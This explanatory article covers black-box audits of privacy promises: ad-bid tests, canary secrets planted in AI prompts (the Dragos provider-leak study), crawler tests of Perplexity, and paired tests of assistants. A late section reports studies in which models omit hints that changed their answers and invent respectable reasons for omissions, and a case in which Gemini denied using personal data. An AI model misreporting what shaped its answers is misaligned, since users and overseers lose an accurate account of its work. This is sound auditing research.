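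Amazon accepted part of the finding. According to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*, the company confirmed that it could use purchases or song requests made through Alexa to choose the ads it placed on its own and other sites. But it called many of the conclusions inaccurate or speculative, and said, "We do not share Alexa requests with advertising networks." After the study came out, Amazon changed its Alexa pages to say that it uses these interactions for ads. IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022) reports that a class action followed.

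The bids don't show whether Amazon shared the data. An advertiser that had received the data would bid more, but so would one that had paid Amazon to reach people interested in fashion without learning who they were. Iqbal and colleagues point out that companies that matched their user identifiers with Amazon's tended to bid more than others. But on average, those companies also bid about three times as much as others for the control account, for which Amazon had no Alexa commands to share.

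#### Legal opt-outs

*Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (Liu, Iqbal and Saxena, 2022) used advertisers' bids to test whether they respect refusals made under privacy law. Under the GDPR, websites need a legal basis, such as consent, before they process personal data for ads. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) instead lets people opt out of the sale of their data. Most sites record the choice through a pop-up from an outside company, which is supposed to pass the choice on to advertisers.

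In both Germany and California, the researchers created browser profiles for 16 interests by visiting 50 websites for each, plus a control with no history. They then used the profiles to visit sites with one of four common consent pop-ups, refused or accepted tracking, and recorded bids over eight further visits.

When the browsers in Germany refused tracking through a pop-up called Cookiebot, they received average bids between 0.35 and 0.38, compared with 0.33 for the control. Bids did not differ significantly between refusing and accepting for any of the 16 interests. Liu and colleagues concluded from results like these that advertisers continued to use the data in many cases.

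The bid data do not fully support that conclusion. Finding no difference may mean that advertisers ignored the refusal, or that the test could not detect their compliance. To rule out the second explanation, the auditor must first show that bids rise when users permit tracking. The Cookiebot test in California does not show this. Browsers that accepted tracking received average bids of between 0.28 and 0.38, and the control received 0.30, so there was little visible targeting that a refusal could have stopped. The result for another pop-up, Didomi, was more informative because bids in California changed significantly when users opted out.

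The network traffic is better evidence. Advertising companies often match the identifiers they have given to the same browser, a practice called *cookie syncing*, and the researchers could see the browser send them. With Cookiebot in Germany, opting out cut the average number of cookie-syncing events per interest from 27 to 1. In California, the average was 11 whether users opted in or out. Across all the tools and both locations, the advertising company PubMatic took part in 1,522 events after users had opted out and 2,641 after they had opted in.

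Cookie syncing after a refusal shows that an identifier was shared, but not that anyone used information about the person's interests. It also does not prove which company was at fault, since the website may have set up its pop-up wrongly and let the tracking code run first. The researchers did not check whether the business in each Californian case was large enough for the CCPA to apply.

### Do phones listen in order to target ads?

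Many people believe that their phones listen to private conversations to target ads. The Alexa study does not support this, because it looked at commands people gave to a device. Tests for secret listening have found little evidence of it so far, although none could rule it out completely.

In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) checked 17,260 Android apps for sound, pictures and video leaving the phone. They found no app that secretly recorded and sent audio, though one app sent a recording of the user's screen to an outside analytics company. Their method searched network traffic for media files, so it could not have detected an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only a few words. It would also have missed an app that listened only under conditions the automated tests never created.

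A smaller test, reported by the BBC in 2019, looked for effects on ads. The security company Wandera put an iPhone and a Samsung phone in a room where pet food adverts played for 30 minutes a day, and a matching pair in a silent room. After three days, the phones in the noisy room had shown no pet food ads. They had used about as much data and battery as the other pair, and far less than a voice assistant would need. This is evidence against constant audio streaming, but a transcript of a hundred words would take up less than a kilobyte and would not have stood out. With two phones in each room and three days of ads, the test would probably also have missed rare or slow targeting.

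People nevertheless have convincing stories about ads that matched something they had recently said, and coincidence alone can produce them. If someone sees 500 ads a week, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a recent remark by luck, the chance of at least one match is about 5% in a week and 93% in a year. At that rate, most people would see a match within a year, and they would not remember the roughly 26,000 ads that didn't match.

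Proxies make ads match people's conversations far more often than chance alone would. Suppose two friends talk about a holiday in Portugal, and that evening one of them sees an ad for flights to Lisbon. The other may have searched for hotels that morning, and an ad system may link the two through a shared address or internet connection. The friend who sees the ad may also resemble other people who have just booked. Sometimes an earlier ad prompts the conversation without anyone consciously noticing it, and people notice only the next one.

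A random draw can separate listening from these other causes. A person could list twenty products of no interest to them, draw ten by lot, and talk about only those ten near the phone, without searching for any of them or typing their names. Someone who does not know the result of the draw would then count the ads for all twenty. Friends' searches and past purchases would affect the drawn and undrawn products alike, so clearly more ads for the ten spoken products would be evidence of listening.

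### When a forbidden attribute returns through proxies

Removing an attribute from an ad system's inputs may barely change the result. Facebook's *Lookalike Audiences* tool took an advertiser's list of customers and found other users who resembled them. In March 2019, after civil rights groups sued over discrimination, Facebook agreed to change the tool for ads about housing, jobs and credit. The new version, *Special Ad Audiences*, was not supposed to consider age, gender or postcode, among other attributes.

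Because Facebook offered both versions, outsiders could compare them. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, 2022) gave each tool the same deliberately skewed lists, such as one made up mostly of women, and measured the audiences each tool produced. The new tool's audiences were nearly as skewed by gender and age as the old tool's. An algorithm that selects people with similar habits can reproduce the gender balance of a list without data on anyone's gender.

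The Special Ad Audiences audit shows that Facebook's remedy did not remove the skew, but it does not show that Facebook broke its undertaking by still using gender as an input. The audit changed the whole list of people, including traits associated with their gender, and those traits could have produced the skew. AdFisher's gender experiment, by contrast, changed only the gender setting and kept the browsers' behaviour the same.

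In a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's parent company Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences and to build a system that reduces the gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who actually see it. The ads a person sees can also reveal their traits to others. Help Net Security's *Privacy risks sit inside the ads that fill your social media feed* describes how an attacker who collects these ads, for instance through a browser extension, could build a profile of the person even where the platform has removed its sensitive targeting options.

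### Ads to minors on TikTok

Since 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has forbidden online platforms to show ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's compliance in December 2025. It found few signs that the paid ads shown to minors depended on their interests, but other commercial videos matched those interests closely.

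The researchers created pairs of accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender, German location and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. After a day of training, each account spent an hour a day on TikTok for ten days. A language model used each video's description to classify whether the video matched the account's interest. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that matched and skipped the rest.

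A second model then sorted the 7,095 videos using frames from each, and classified 1,346 as commercial. *Formal ads* are commercial videos that an advertiser pays TikTok to show. The other commercial videos are promotions by influencers and brands that do not pay TikTok for distribution, and most of these carried no label. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's classification of ad types in about 90% of cases.

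| Account | Formal ads matching its interest | Other promotions matching its interest |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness, 17 | None shown | 40 of 45 |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 |
| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 |

Ads on popular topics will match some users' interests by chance, so Solarova and colleagues compared each account with the others in its age group. For the 20-year-old interested in fitness, 19% of formal ads concerned fitness, compared with 9% for the other two adults. That difference was significant, as was the one for the adult interested in gaming. Among the minors, only the gaming account had a difference marked as significant, which they rightly discounted because it rested on seven ads. Their test is unreliable for such small numbers, and an exact calculation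 gives a p-value of about 8%.

The minors' results are consistent with TikTok obeying the ban, but 28 formal ads are too few to show that it does. Four of those ads (14%) matched the account's interest, compared with 21% for the adults. Even if the true rate for minors were also 21%, a sample of 28 would contain four or fewer matches about a quarter of the time. The clearest difference is in the number of formal ads. The three adults saw 515, although the 16-year-old interested in beauty saw more than the 21-year-old.

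The evidence of profiling is much stronger for the other promotions. Around 90% of those shown to each minor matched the account's interest, while at most 6% of those shown to the other minors were about the same topic. The DSA's ban does not cover these videos, because the DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote. A video that a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to make is therefore not an advertisement under the DSA if nobody pays TikTok to promote it. Other EU rules forbid hidden marketing, but according to Solarova and colleagues, none specifically requires platforms to stop it from reaching minors through profiling.

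The researchers describe this profiling as five to eight times stronger than that of formal ads shown to adults. This comparison needs care because each account had liked every video on its topic, and TikTok's feed is designed to supply more of the same. A 16-year-old who likes gaming videos will receive more of them, including some promotions. The experiment shows that profiling brings commercial content to minors, but it does not show that TikTok treats such content differently from ordinary videos. Testing that would require comparing how closely the promotions and the non-commercial videos matched each account's interest.

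### AI agents as sock puppets

The TikTok accounts liked and bookmarked everything on one topic and skipped the rest, which is not how teenagers behave. Realistic behaviour matters because what an account does affects what the platform shows it, which in turn affects what the account does next. In the fitness pair, for example, the adult account received much shorter videos and got through 2,341 of them, while the minor's account got through 876.

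In the experiment on X described in the previous section, Morosini and colleagues let a language model decide how each account behaved. They based each account's persona on US census data and a Pew Research Center classification of political attitudes. For 24 days from the US presidential election of November 2024, the model read posts and chose whether to like them, follow their authors, open the replies or move on. The accounts saw posts more than 200,000 times.

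Let π be the persona's way of behaving, S a signal that the platform can see, such as age, and Y the outcome, such as the share of political posts. The quantity that the researchers wanted to measure is

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

This is the difference in the average outcome when the same persona displays one age rather than another. Both terms use the same π, so they share any bias in the model, such as a tendency to choose political posts more often than a real person would.

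The actions can still diverge. If X shows the "older" account different posts on the first day, the model will like different things, and X will respond to those likes on the second day. The result therefore measures the effect of the displayed age together with everything that follows from it. This is usually what an auditor of a promise not to use age should measure, because the whole chain begins with the forbidden information. The result does not separate the direct effect of age from the effect of the later likes.

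In the same experiment, X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning material than its chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. The study did not examine ads, but its design would work for them.

A black-box audit could test OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT will not use past chats to choose ads when a user has turned ad personalisation off. The auditor would create accounts on a plan that shows ads, turn the setting off in all of them and have a model hold a week of ordinary conversations in each. In a randomly chosen group of accounts, the model would also discuss buying a tent. On the eighth day, the auditor would open a new chat in every account, ask the same unrelated question, such as one about weekend plans, and count the tent ads in each group. Repeating the test on a second set of accounts with personalisation turned on would show whether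 it could detect the use of past chats.

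## What do planted secrets reveal about private messages and prompts?

The tent test needs groups of accounts because anyone may see a tent ad for unrelated reasons. An auditor can remove most of this uncertainty by planting a *canary*, a unique text, link or credential too random for anyone to come across by chance. If the canary later appears somewhere, or somebody uses it, the auditor knows which message it came from.

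### How a canary identifies a leak

To make a link canary, the auditor randomly generates a web address on a server they control. The auditor puts this link in exactly one message, sends the message through one channel, and keeps the only other copy in a protected list. If anyone opens the link, the server records the time, the visitor's internet address and the type of software that made the request. A credential canary works the same way but uses a password or key instead of a link. A common choice is a key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), because the account's logs show every attempt to use the key.

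Nobody will guess a planted secret if it is long enough. A link ending in 32 random hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f) is one of 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities. If an auditor has two million of these links in circulation and someone guesses a billion links a second for a year, the chance of finding even one is about 2 in 10¹⁶. Eight random characters would be too few, because they allow only 4.3 billion possibilities and about one guess in 2,150 would succeed. With a long secret, the auditor needs no permutation test, because a single hit shows that a copy of the secret got out of the message. The auditor still has to find out who had it and why they used it.

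Using a separate canary link for each channel helps the auditor find the source of a leak. Suppose the auditor wants to test whether Tom's AI agent leaks his mail. The auditor sends one link to a mailbox connected to the agent, sends a second to an identical mailbox without an agent, and types a third directly into a chat with the agent. If someone opens the first and third links but not the second, the agent is the likely source. If someone opens the first and second but not the third, the auditor has reason to suspect the email service. A leak may affect only some messages, so the auditor should send many links through each channel.

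The argument fails if the auditor leaks the secret. A colleague might paste the list into a shared document, or a browser extension might report the link when the auditor tests it. The auditor can check for leaks by generating several thousand extra canaries, storing them with the others and never sending them. If someone uses one of these, it leaked from the auditor's side.

### Links in private messages

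Journalists and security companies tried this method on social networks more than a decade ago. In October 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that sending a web link in a private Facebook message could raise the count on the linked page's "Like" button. On a page that nobody else knows about, the count starts at zero, so any rise must come from the message. Facebook confirmed that the count included links shared in private messages, and said it passed on no information about the users. Because links in the messages changed a public number, Facebook had used the messages as well as accessed them.

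In 2013 the Swiss security company High-Tech Bridge tested 50 social networks, email services and other sites. It sent a different secret link through each service's private messages and watched its own server for visits over ten days. Six services opened their links: Facebook, Twitter, Google+, Formspring and the link shorteners Bitly and Goo.gl. This evidence covers more companies than the *Journal*'s but proves less about each, because a visit in a server log shows only that a company's software read the link and requested the page, not what the company did next.

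Two Facebook users sued the company in December 2013, alleging that it scanned private messages to build profiles of users. They cited High-Tech Bridge's test, and their lawyers later examined Facebook's source code. In a settlement that a judge approved in 2017, Facebook confirmed that it had stopped using links from messages to raise Like counts, compile statistics for website owners and recommend pages to other users. Outside tests had revealed only the first of these three uses. Users received no money, and Facebook agreed to publish one sentence about the practice in its help pages for a year.

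### Innocent causes of a hit

A messaging service can have good reasons to open a link. Many apps fetch the linked page to show its title and a picture beneath the message. Security software opens links to check for malware or fraud, and may run on the sender's device, on the recipient's, or in a mail filter between them. An AI assistant that can browse the web may open a link in a prompt to answer it.

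Some visitors reach a planted web address without having seen the message that contains it. When a website gets the certificate that browsers need for a secure connection, the certificate authority normally adds the site's name to a public log, and automated programs visit newly listed names. These logs can therefore expose a secret in the site's name, such as k7f3 in k7f3.example.com, but not one placed after the slash in the address.

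The details of the visit help to separate these causes. A request to generate a preview normally arrives within seconds. A first visit three days later means that someone kept the link, though it doesn't reveal why. The auditor can also put a second canary on the linked page. Malware scanning doesn't require keeping the page after the check, so if the second canary turns up elsewhere, someone saved or passed on what the scanner fetched.

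Use of a planted credential is less ambiguous evidence than a visit to a planted link. Some security tools test whether a key they have found is live, but that takes only one harmless identity check, so a visitor who logs in and starts searching for files is doing more than testing the key.

### The Dragos study

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November 2026, reports the largest canary test of AI services so far. Between July and November, HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique link and a set of credentials, including keys to an empty AWS account. The team then waited for someone to use them.

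Many of these services involve more than one company. An *inference provider* runs AI models on its own computers and sells access to them. A *router* such as OpenRouter passes a customer's request to one of many providers. Customers can mark a request for zero data retention, and the router should send it only to providers that promise not to store it. Moore's team found that every company along the route can see the whole prompt and answer, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net.

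#### Thefts from three providers

Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, and none knew until the researchers told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest break-in began in mid-July. The largest involved about two hundred AWS keys. The researchers had sent each key in exactly one request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The thief had obtained every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model processed them, so the thief was probably copying requests as they arrived.

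A thief who copied a random 95% of the traffic would have had less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of catching all two hundred keys. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because an outsider can only work out when the copying took place from the thefts themselves. Even so, a long unbroken run of stolen requests is hard to explain unless the thief was copying nearly everything, and Dragos concluded that the thief had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too.

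The thief's use of the keys rules out an innocent scan. In some cases the thief tested them within hours, then listed storage folders, searched for more passwords and tried to create new users to keep access. These attempts produced tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers, since a single rented server used secrets from both. Giving each request its own canary makes it possible to connect two leaks as well as tell them apart.

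#### Resellers who kept a log

The second finding came from an online marketplace where individuals resell access to AI models and the seller with the lowest price receives the request. Some sellers offered very low prices, turned on logging and collected the prompts without having to break into anything. One of them, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into the login of the researchers' test servers. The same computer then tried several of the planted AWS keys.

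The team had sent one of those keys only through a different router, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. Customers could not have learned this from the answers, which may have looked normal. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

#### Links opened by MiniMax

The third finding is the most relevant to whether a provider keeps its own promises. One Chinese AI company's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They also opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the marking did not visibly protect them. Dragos did not name the company at first, but Moore later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters.

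The researchers could trace the visits to MiniMax because some companies that offer its models run them themselves, while others pass requests on to MiniMax's own cloud. According to *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), an account of the Reuters report in the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, visitors using an internet connection in Singapore opened the links two to three days later, but only when the requests had gone to MiniMax's cloud. Since the model was the same in both cases, the difference had to come from where it ran.

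On 24 November MiniMax said that a security system had extracted links from requests forwarded by other companies, logged them and automatically opened some to check for threats. MiniMax said it had since deleted the links and turned the system off on the routes it had identified. Apart from the system opening links, it said, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had received prompts or answers. Atlas Cloud, an American provider that had been forwarding requests to MiniMax, said this explanation fitted its own findings, but it stopped forwarding requests and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three MiniMax models as exposed.

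Malware scanning is a plausible explanation for most of the visits, but it doesn't explain what happened after the automatic visits stopped on 22 October. Someone then tried to download private code repositories that the prompts had mentioned, which a malware scanner would not obviously need to do. The researchers saw this only with MiniMax's models, and they don't know who was responsible.

Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had the full link from another source. The Hacker News infers that the full prompt was stored, but a log of links like the one MiniMax described would have been enough. The visitors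 may have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint. In any of these cases, someone had kept the link for 24 days. MiniMax did not comment on the chat or on the attempts to download code.

The News International wrote that MiniMax "admitted the data breach", which goes further than the company's statement. MiniMax admitted to storing and opening links, but said it had found no wider leak.

#### What the other companies said

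OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It said it had removed three providers, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter included some endpoints as a precaution, so not all 125 are proven violations. It also said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and that it was adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continuously.

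The German journalist Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Dragos: Prompts bei KI-Anbietern abgegriffen* that neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into. He also collected the explanations that three other providers had published, which, together with MiniMax's, describe four quite different events.

| Company | Its explanation | What happened to the prompts |
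|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent accidentally published an access key, and someone used it to download saved samples of prompts | Storage, then theft |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked the usual protections and could read requests as it processed them | Theft, with no storage needed |
| Novita | A routing error sent more requests to MiniMax's own service than customers expected | Disclosure to another company |
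| MiniMax | A security system logged links and opened some of them | Storage and use of the links |

Together AI provided the clearest confirmation of a canary from inside a company. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Together AI said it had collected the samples with authorisation, for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July.

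### Storage, theft and deliberate use

In two of the three break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. A thief can copy requests as they arrive, even if the provider stores nothing, and Phala's explanation describes this kind of theft. As Moore put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The theft of a customer's secret therefore doesn't show that the provider broke its promise not to store prompts.

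To show that the provider had stored a stolen prompt, an auditor would need to know when the break-in began. If an attacker got in on 15 July and later used a key that the auditor had sent on 1 July, the provider must have kept that key for two weeks. The provider's records might show when the break-in began, but canaries alone can't, because the first theft an auditor sees may come long after the attacker got in.

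Evidence of storage is stronger when the delay occurred in the company's own systems. MiniMax has said that it logged links from requests marked for zero data retention. A link can itself be confidential, for instance when it opens a shared document without a password, so logging it is a form of retention even if the rest of the prompt is deleted. Dragos also found that a large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. A customer of a search service would expect the first visit, but the later ones show that the provider had kept the link. This breaks a promise only if the provider had promised to delete it.

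It can also be unclear who made the promise. A customer who marks a request for zero data retention at a router has an agreement with the router. The router relies on the provider, which may forward the request to a third company. If the provider promised not to store the request and then sent it to MiniMax without passing on that condition, the provider is at fault even though the log was on MiniMax's servers. A canary identifies the route on which the leak occurred, but an auditor needs the contracts to determine which company on that route broke its promise.

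None of the hits shows that a provider trained a model on the prompts. A program that recognises web addresses can open a link, and that program may have no connection with training. To test for training, an auditor needs marked text that a model would learn and later reproduce or recognise. That test requires different statistics.

The study also doesn't show how common leaks are among providers. The team used two million prompts, but the rate depends on how many providers it tested, and the published accounts don't give that number. Three break-ins among ten providers would be a much higher rate than three among three hundred. If nobody touched a canary at a given provider, that is much weaker evidence that the provider didn't leak than a touched canary would be that it did.

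### Web pages that crawlers should not read

Canaries can also test promises about material on the open web. A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs, or *crawlers*, may visit which pages. The file cannot block crawlers, so it works only if companies honour it. In 2025 two companies used canaries to accuse Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of getting around such restrictions. In these tests, an answer that contains the planted text suggests a leak, so the text must be something a model could not guess.

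#### Cloudflare's closed websites

In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, published the results of a test using several newly bought domains. No search engine had indexed them, nothing on the public web linked to them, and their robots.txt files told all crawlers to stay away. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about each domain and received detailed information about its contents. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, other visitors appeared that identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and came from IP addresses Perplexity had not listed. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped.

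A Perplexity spokesman told the news site TechCrunch that Cloudflare's screenshots showed no access to any content. In a blog post, the company argued that when software fetches a page because a user has asked about it, the software is acting for that user, like a browser, and isn't a crawler collecting pages in advance. The post also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to Perplexity millions of daily requests from BrowserBase, an outside service that Perplexity used only occasionally.

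Any error over BrowserBase would undermine Cloudflare's estimate of how much hidden traffic Perplexity generates, but it would not explain how Perplexity could describe a website that nobody else knew about. The argument about users is stronger, because Cloudflare named the domains in its questions and so invited a visit. The test is good evidence that Perplexity would fetch a page despite a robots.txt file, but it does not show that Perplexity collected pages before anyone asked for them or kept them afterwards.

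To test for storage, Cloudflare could have taken the site offline after the first question, waited a week and asked about the planted text from a new account without naming the domain. A correct answer would have had to come from a stored copy.

#### Reddit's test post

In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that it accused of collecting data from Google's search results. According to Reddit's complaint, Perplexity had said in 2024 that it would respect Reddit's robots.txt file, but its answers later cited Reddit about forty times as often as before. So Reddit created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's search engine could reproduce what the post said.

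Reddit's test identifies how the text reached Perplexity better than Cloudflare's test does, because Reddit left only one route open. If only Google could see the post, the text must have passed through Google, most likely through a program that copied Google's search results. Reddit could check its records to confirm that no other visitor had loaded the page. The test does not establish whether Perplexity copied the results itself or bought them from another company, and Reddit's complaint allows for both.

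The same evidence makes it harder to say that Perplexity broke a promise about robots.txt. Reddit's file governs visits to Reddit's servers, and the test suggests that Perplexity obtained this post without visiting them. If so, Perplexity would have kept a promise not to crawl Reddit but broken a promise not to use Reddit's content without permission.

Perplexity replied in a post on Reddit that the lawsuit was a show of force in Reddit's negotiations with other companies over training data. It also said that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions but does not train AI models on them. A canary that appears in a search answer within hours doesn't contradict the claim about training, because the search engine could have found and quoted the post without any change to the underlying model.

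## Can paired questions show what an assistant draws on when it answers?

Assistants can look up private information while they answer, much as Perplexity's search engine looked up Reddit's test post. When someone searches their mail, Gmail finds the most relevant emails and then generates an answer from them, as Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* explains.

Mail is only one possible source. Google (2026) says the information its Gemini apps may receive includes connected apps, Search and YouTube history, the page open in Chrome and data from the user's phone. An assistant may also have stored memories of earlier chats, or a document that the user has told it to ignore. An auditor can test whether one of these sources affects the answers by removing it and seeing what changes.

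### Comparing answers with and without the item

In a *paired test*, the auditor asks the same question many times with the forbidden item present and many times without it, then compares the two sets of answers. To test a stored memory, the auditor saves it in half the accounts and a neutral fact in the others. To test location, the auditor changes the location the device reports but keeps the language and time zone the same. To test text the model should ignore, the auditor keeps the instruction to ignore it but replaces the text with other text of the same length. The system has access to this text by design, so only a change in the answers can show a problem.

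Suppose a provider promises that a connected mailbox has no effect on answers once the user turns personalisation off. The auditor sets up 200 fake accounts for Tom with personalisation off and randomly chooses 100 of them to receive Maria's email about the baby. The rest get the email about the boiler. Each account asks once, in a new chat, what to do on Saturday afternoon. Someone who doesn't know which email each account received then counts the answers that mention babies.

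| Email in the mailbox | Answers mentioning babies | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's | 14 | 86 |
| Boiler | 4 | 96 |

By chance alone, 14 or more of the 18 answers about babies would fall in the first group about 1.2% of the time, which is the p-value. When no single word reveals the effect, the auditor can compare the meanings of the answers instead, as Rauba and colleagues do.

A single screenshot from this experiment would prove very little, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the true rates are 14% with Maria's email and 4% without it, an answer about babies is only three and a half times as likely with the email. Among 1,000 users without the email, about 40 would still get a baby suggestion, and the few of them with a pregnant sister might well post it online. A screenshot of an ordinary answer would also be weak evidence that the assistant didn't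 use the email, since 86% of the accounts with the email got one.

A single answer is much stronger evidence if it contains something the model could not have guessed. In July 2024 a user, Bankston, complained that Gemini had summarised his tax return, unasked, when he opened it in Google Docs. An accurate summary of an unpublished tax return has to come from the return, so one summary is enough to show that Gemini used it. The dispute was about whether Gemini had permission to do so. According to Tom's Hardware's *User alleges Gemini AI scanning Google Drive hosted PDF files* (2024), Google replied that users must first enable Gemini in Workspace. Bankston's report alone could not establish which settings had been on.

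Auditors should therefore plant canaries where they can. But an assistant may use an email without repeating anything from it, and subtle effects take many answers to detect. With a 5% false positive rate, 100 answers in each group give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 14%. Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% with the same power takes about 1,500 answers in each group.

As with ads, 100 answers from one account do not count as 100 separate observations. But when an auditor sends requests through an API that keeps no memory, they can toss a coin before each request and count every answer separately.

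### Why asking the assistant is not a test

Users often just ask the assistant whether it read their email. The reply is also generated text, and the model may have no reliable record of what shaped its earlier answer. Researchers can check such accounts by using a paired comparison to establish that an item changed the answer, then seeing whether the model's account mentions that item.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, a supposed answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and a claim that the model had chosen that answer before. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer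 in these tests, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and in 69.7% of those cases it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study, but Young's hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous, and the model may have changed between the studies. A second grading method gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases, so grading alone can make a large difference. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for other assistants, but in both studies models often didn't mention a hint that had changed their answer.

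The hint most like a stored memory was a statement that the model had picked a certain answer "in a previous conversation". Models acknowledged this hint least often, in 35.5% of cases.

Most users read only the final answer, which reveals even less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they know. A simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, and nobody had asked these models where their answers came from.

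In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and collected 100 answers to each. They then repeated the requests but inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. DeepSeek-R1 named the obvious choice in 99.7% of its lists without the insertion and in 26.4% with it.

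The researchers then asked questions like "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" The three models gave the inserted reason in 1%, 5% and 18% of their replies when it was absurd (a hatred of humans), and in 14%, 35% and 71% when it was plausible. Otherwise they tended to make up a respectable reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

The rates for plausible reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues report one follow-up for every altered run, which would include runs where the list still contained the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its lists when the reason was plausible. If the count includes those runs, its 35% rate could be as high as 63% among the lists that lacked the item. A sentence planted in a model's reasoning also differs from an email or a saved memory. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message in a small comparison,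 the models attributed the omission to the user's request.

Models also give misleading accounts of their reasoning without any planted hint, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found with ordinary test questions. FeedBagel's *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data* summarises a case from everyday use in which Gemini answered a routine programming question and added that the developer had previously used a tool called Alembic. Gemini then denied having access to personal information, but the reasoning under "Show thinking" referred to the developer's past use of tools. That reasoning is a good lead for an auditor to follow up with a paired test. The denial is almost no evidence either way, and a confession would be little better, because a model can also claim to have used a source it never opened.

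### Is a document in the database?

Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents. For each question, a search program finds the most relevant passages and the model answers from them. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. A publisher may want to check whether a collection contains its articles after the company promised to leave them out. The publisher can't remove the articles from the company's database to make a paired test, so it needs another comparison.

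One approach is to ask about details that appear only in the document. If the database contains the document, the search will probably find it and the answer will include those details. If not, the model must refuse or invent something. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes a test that needs only five such questions. *DCMI* (2025) uses yes-or-no questions and asks each one again with slightly altered wording. Some models answer yes to nearly anything, so a yes to both versions is no evidence about the document.

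An assistant can still answer correctly without using the publisher's document, because the model may have learned the fact in training or the database may hold another article that reports it. The publisher can rule out both explanations by planting a document with invented facts, such as the phone number of a bakery that doesn't exist. Planting some kind of signal in the documents beforehand is now the dominant design, according to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026).

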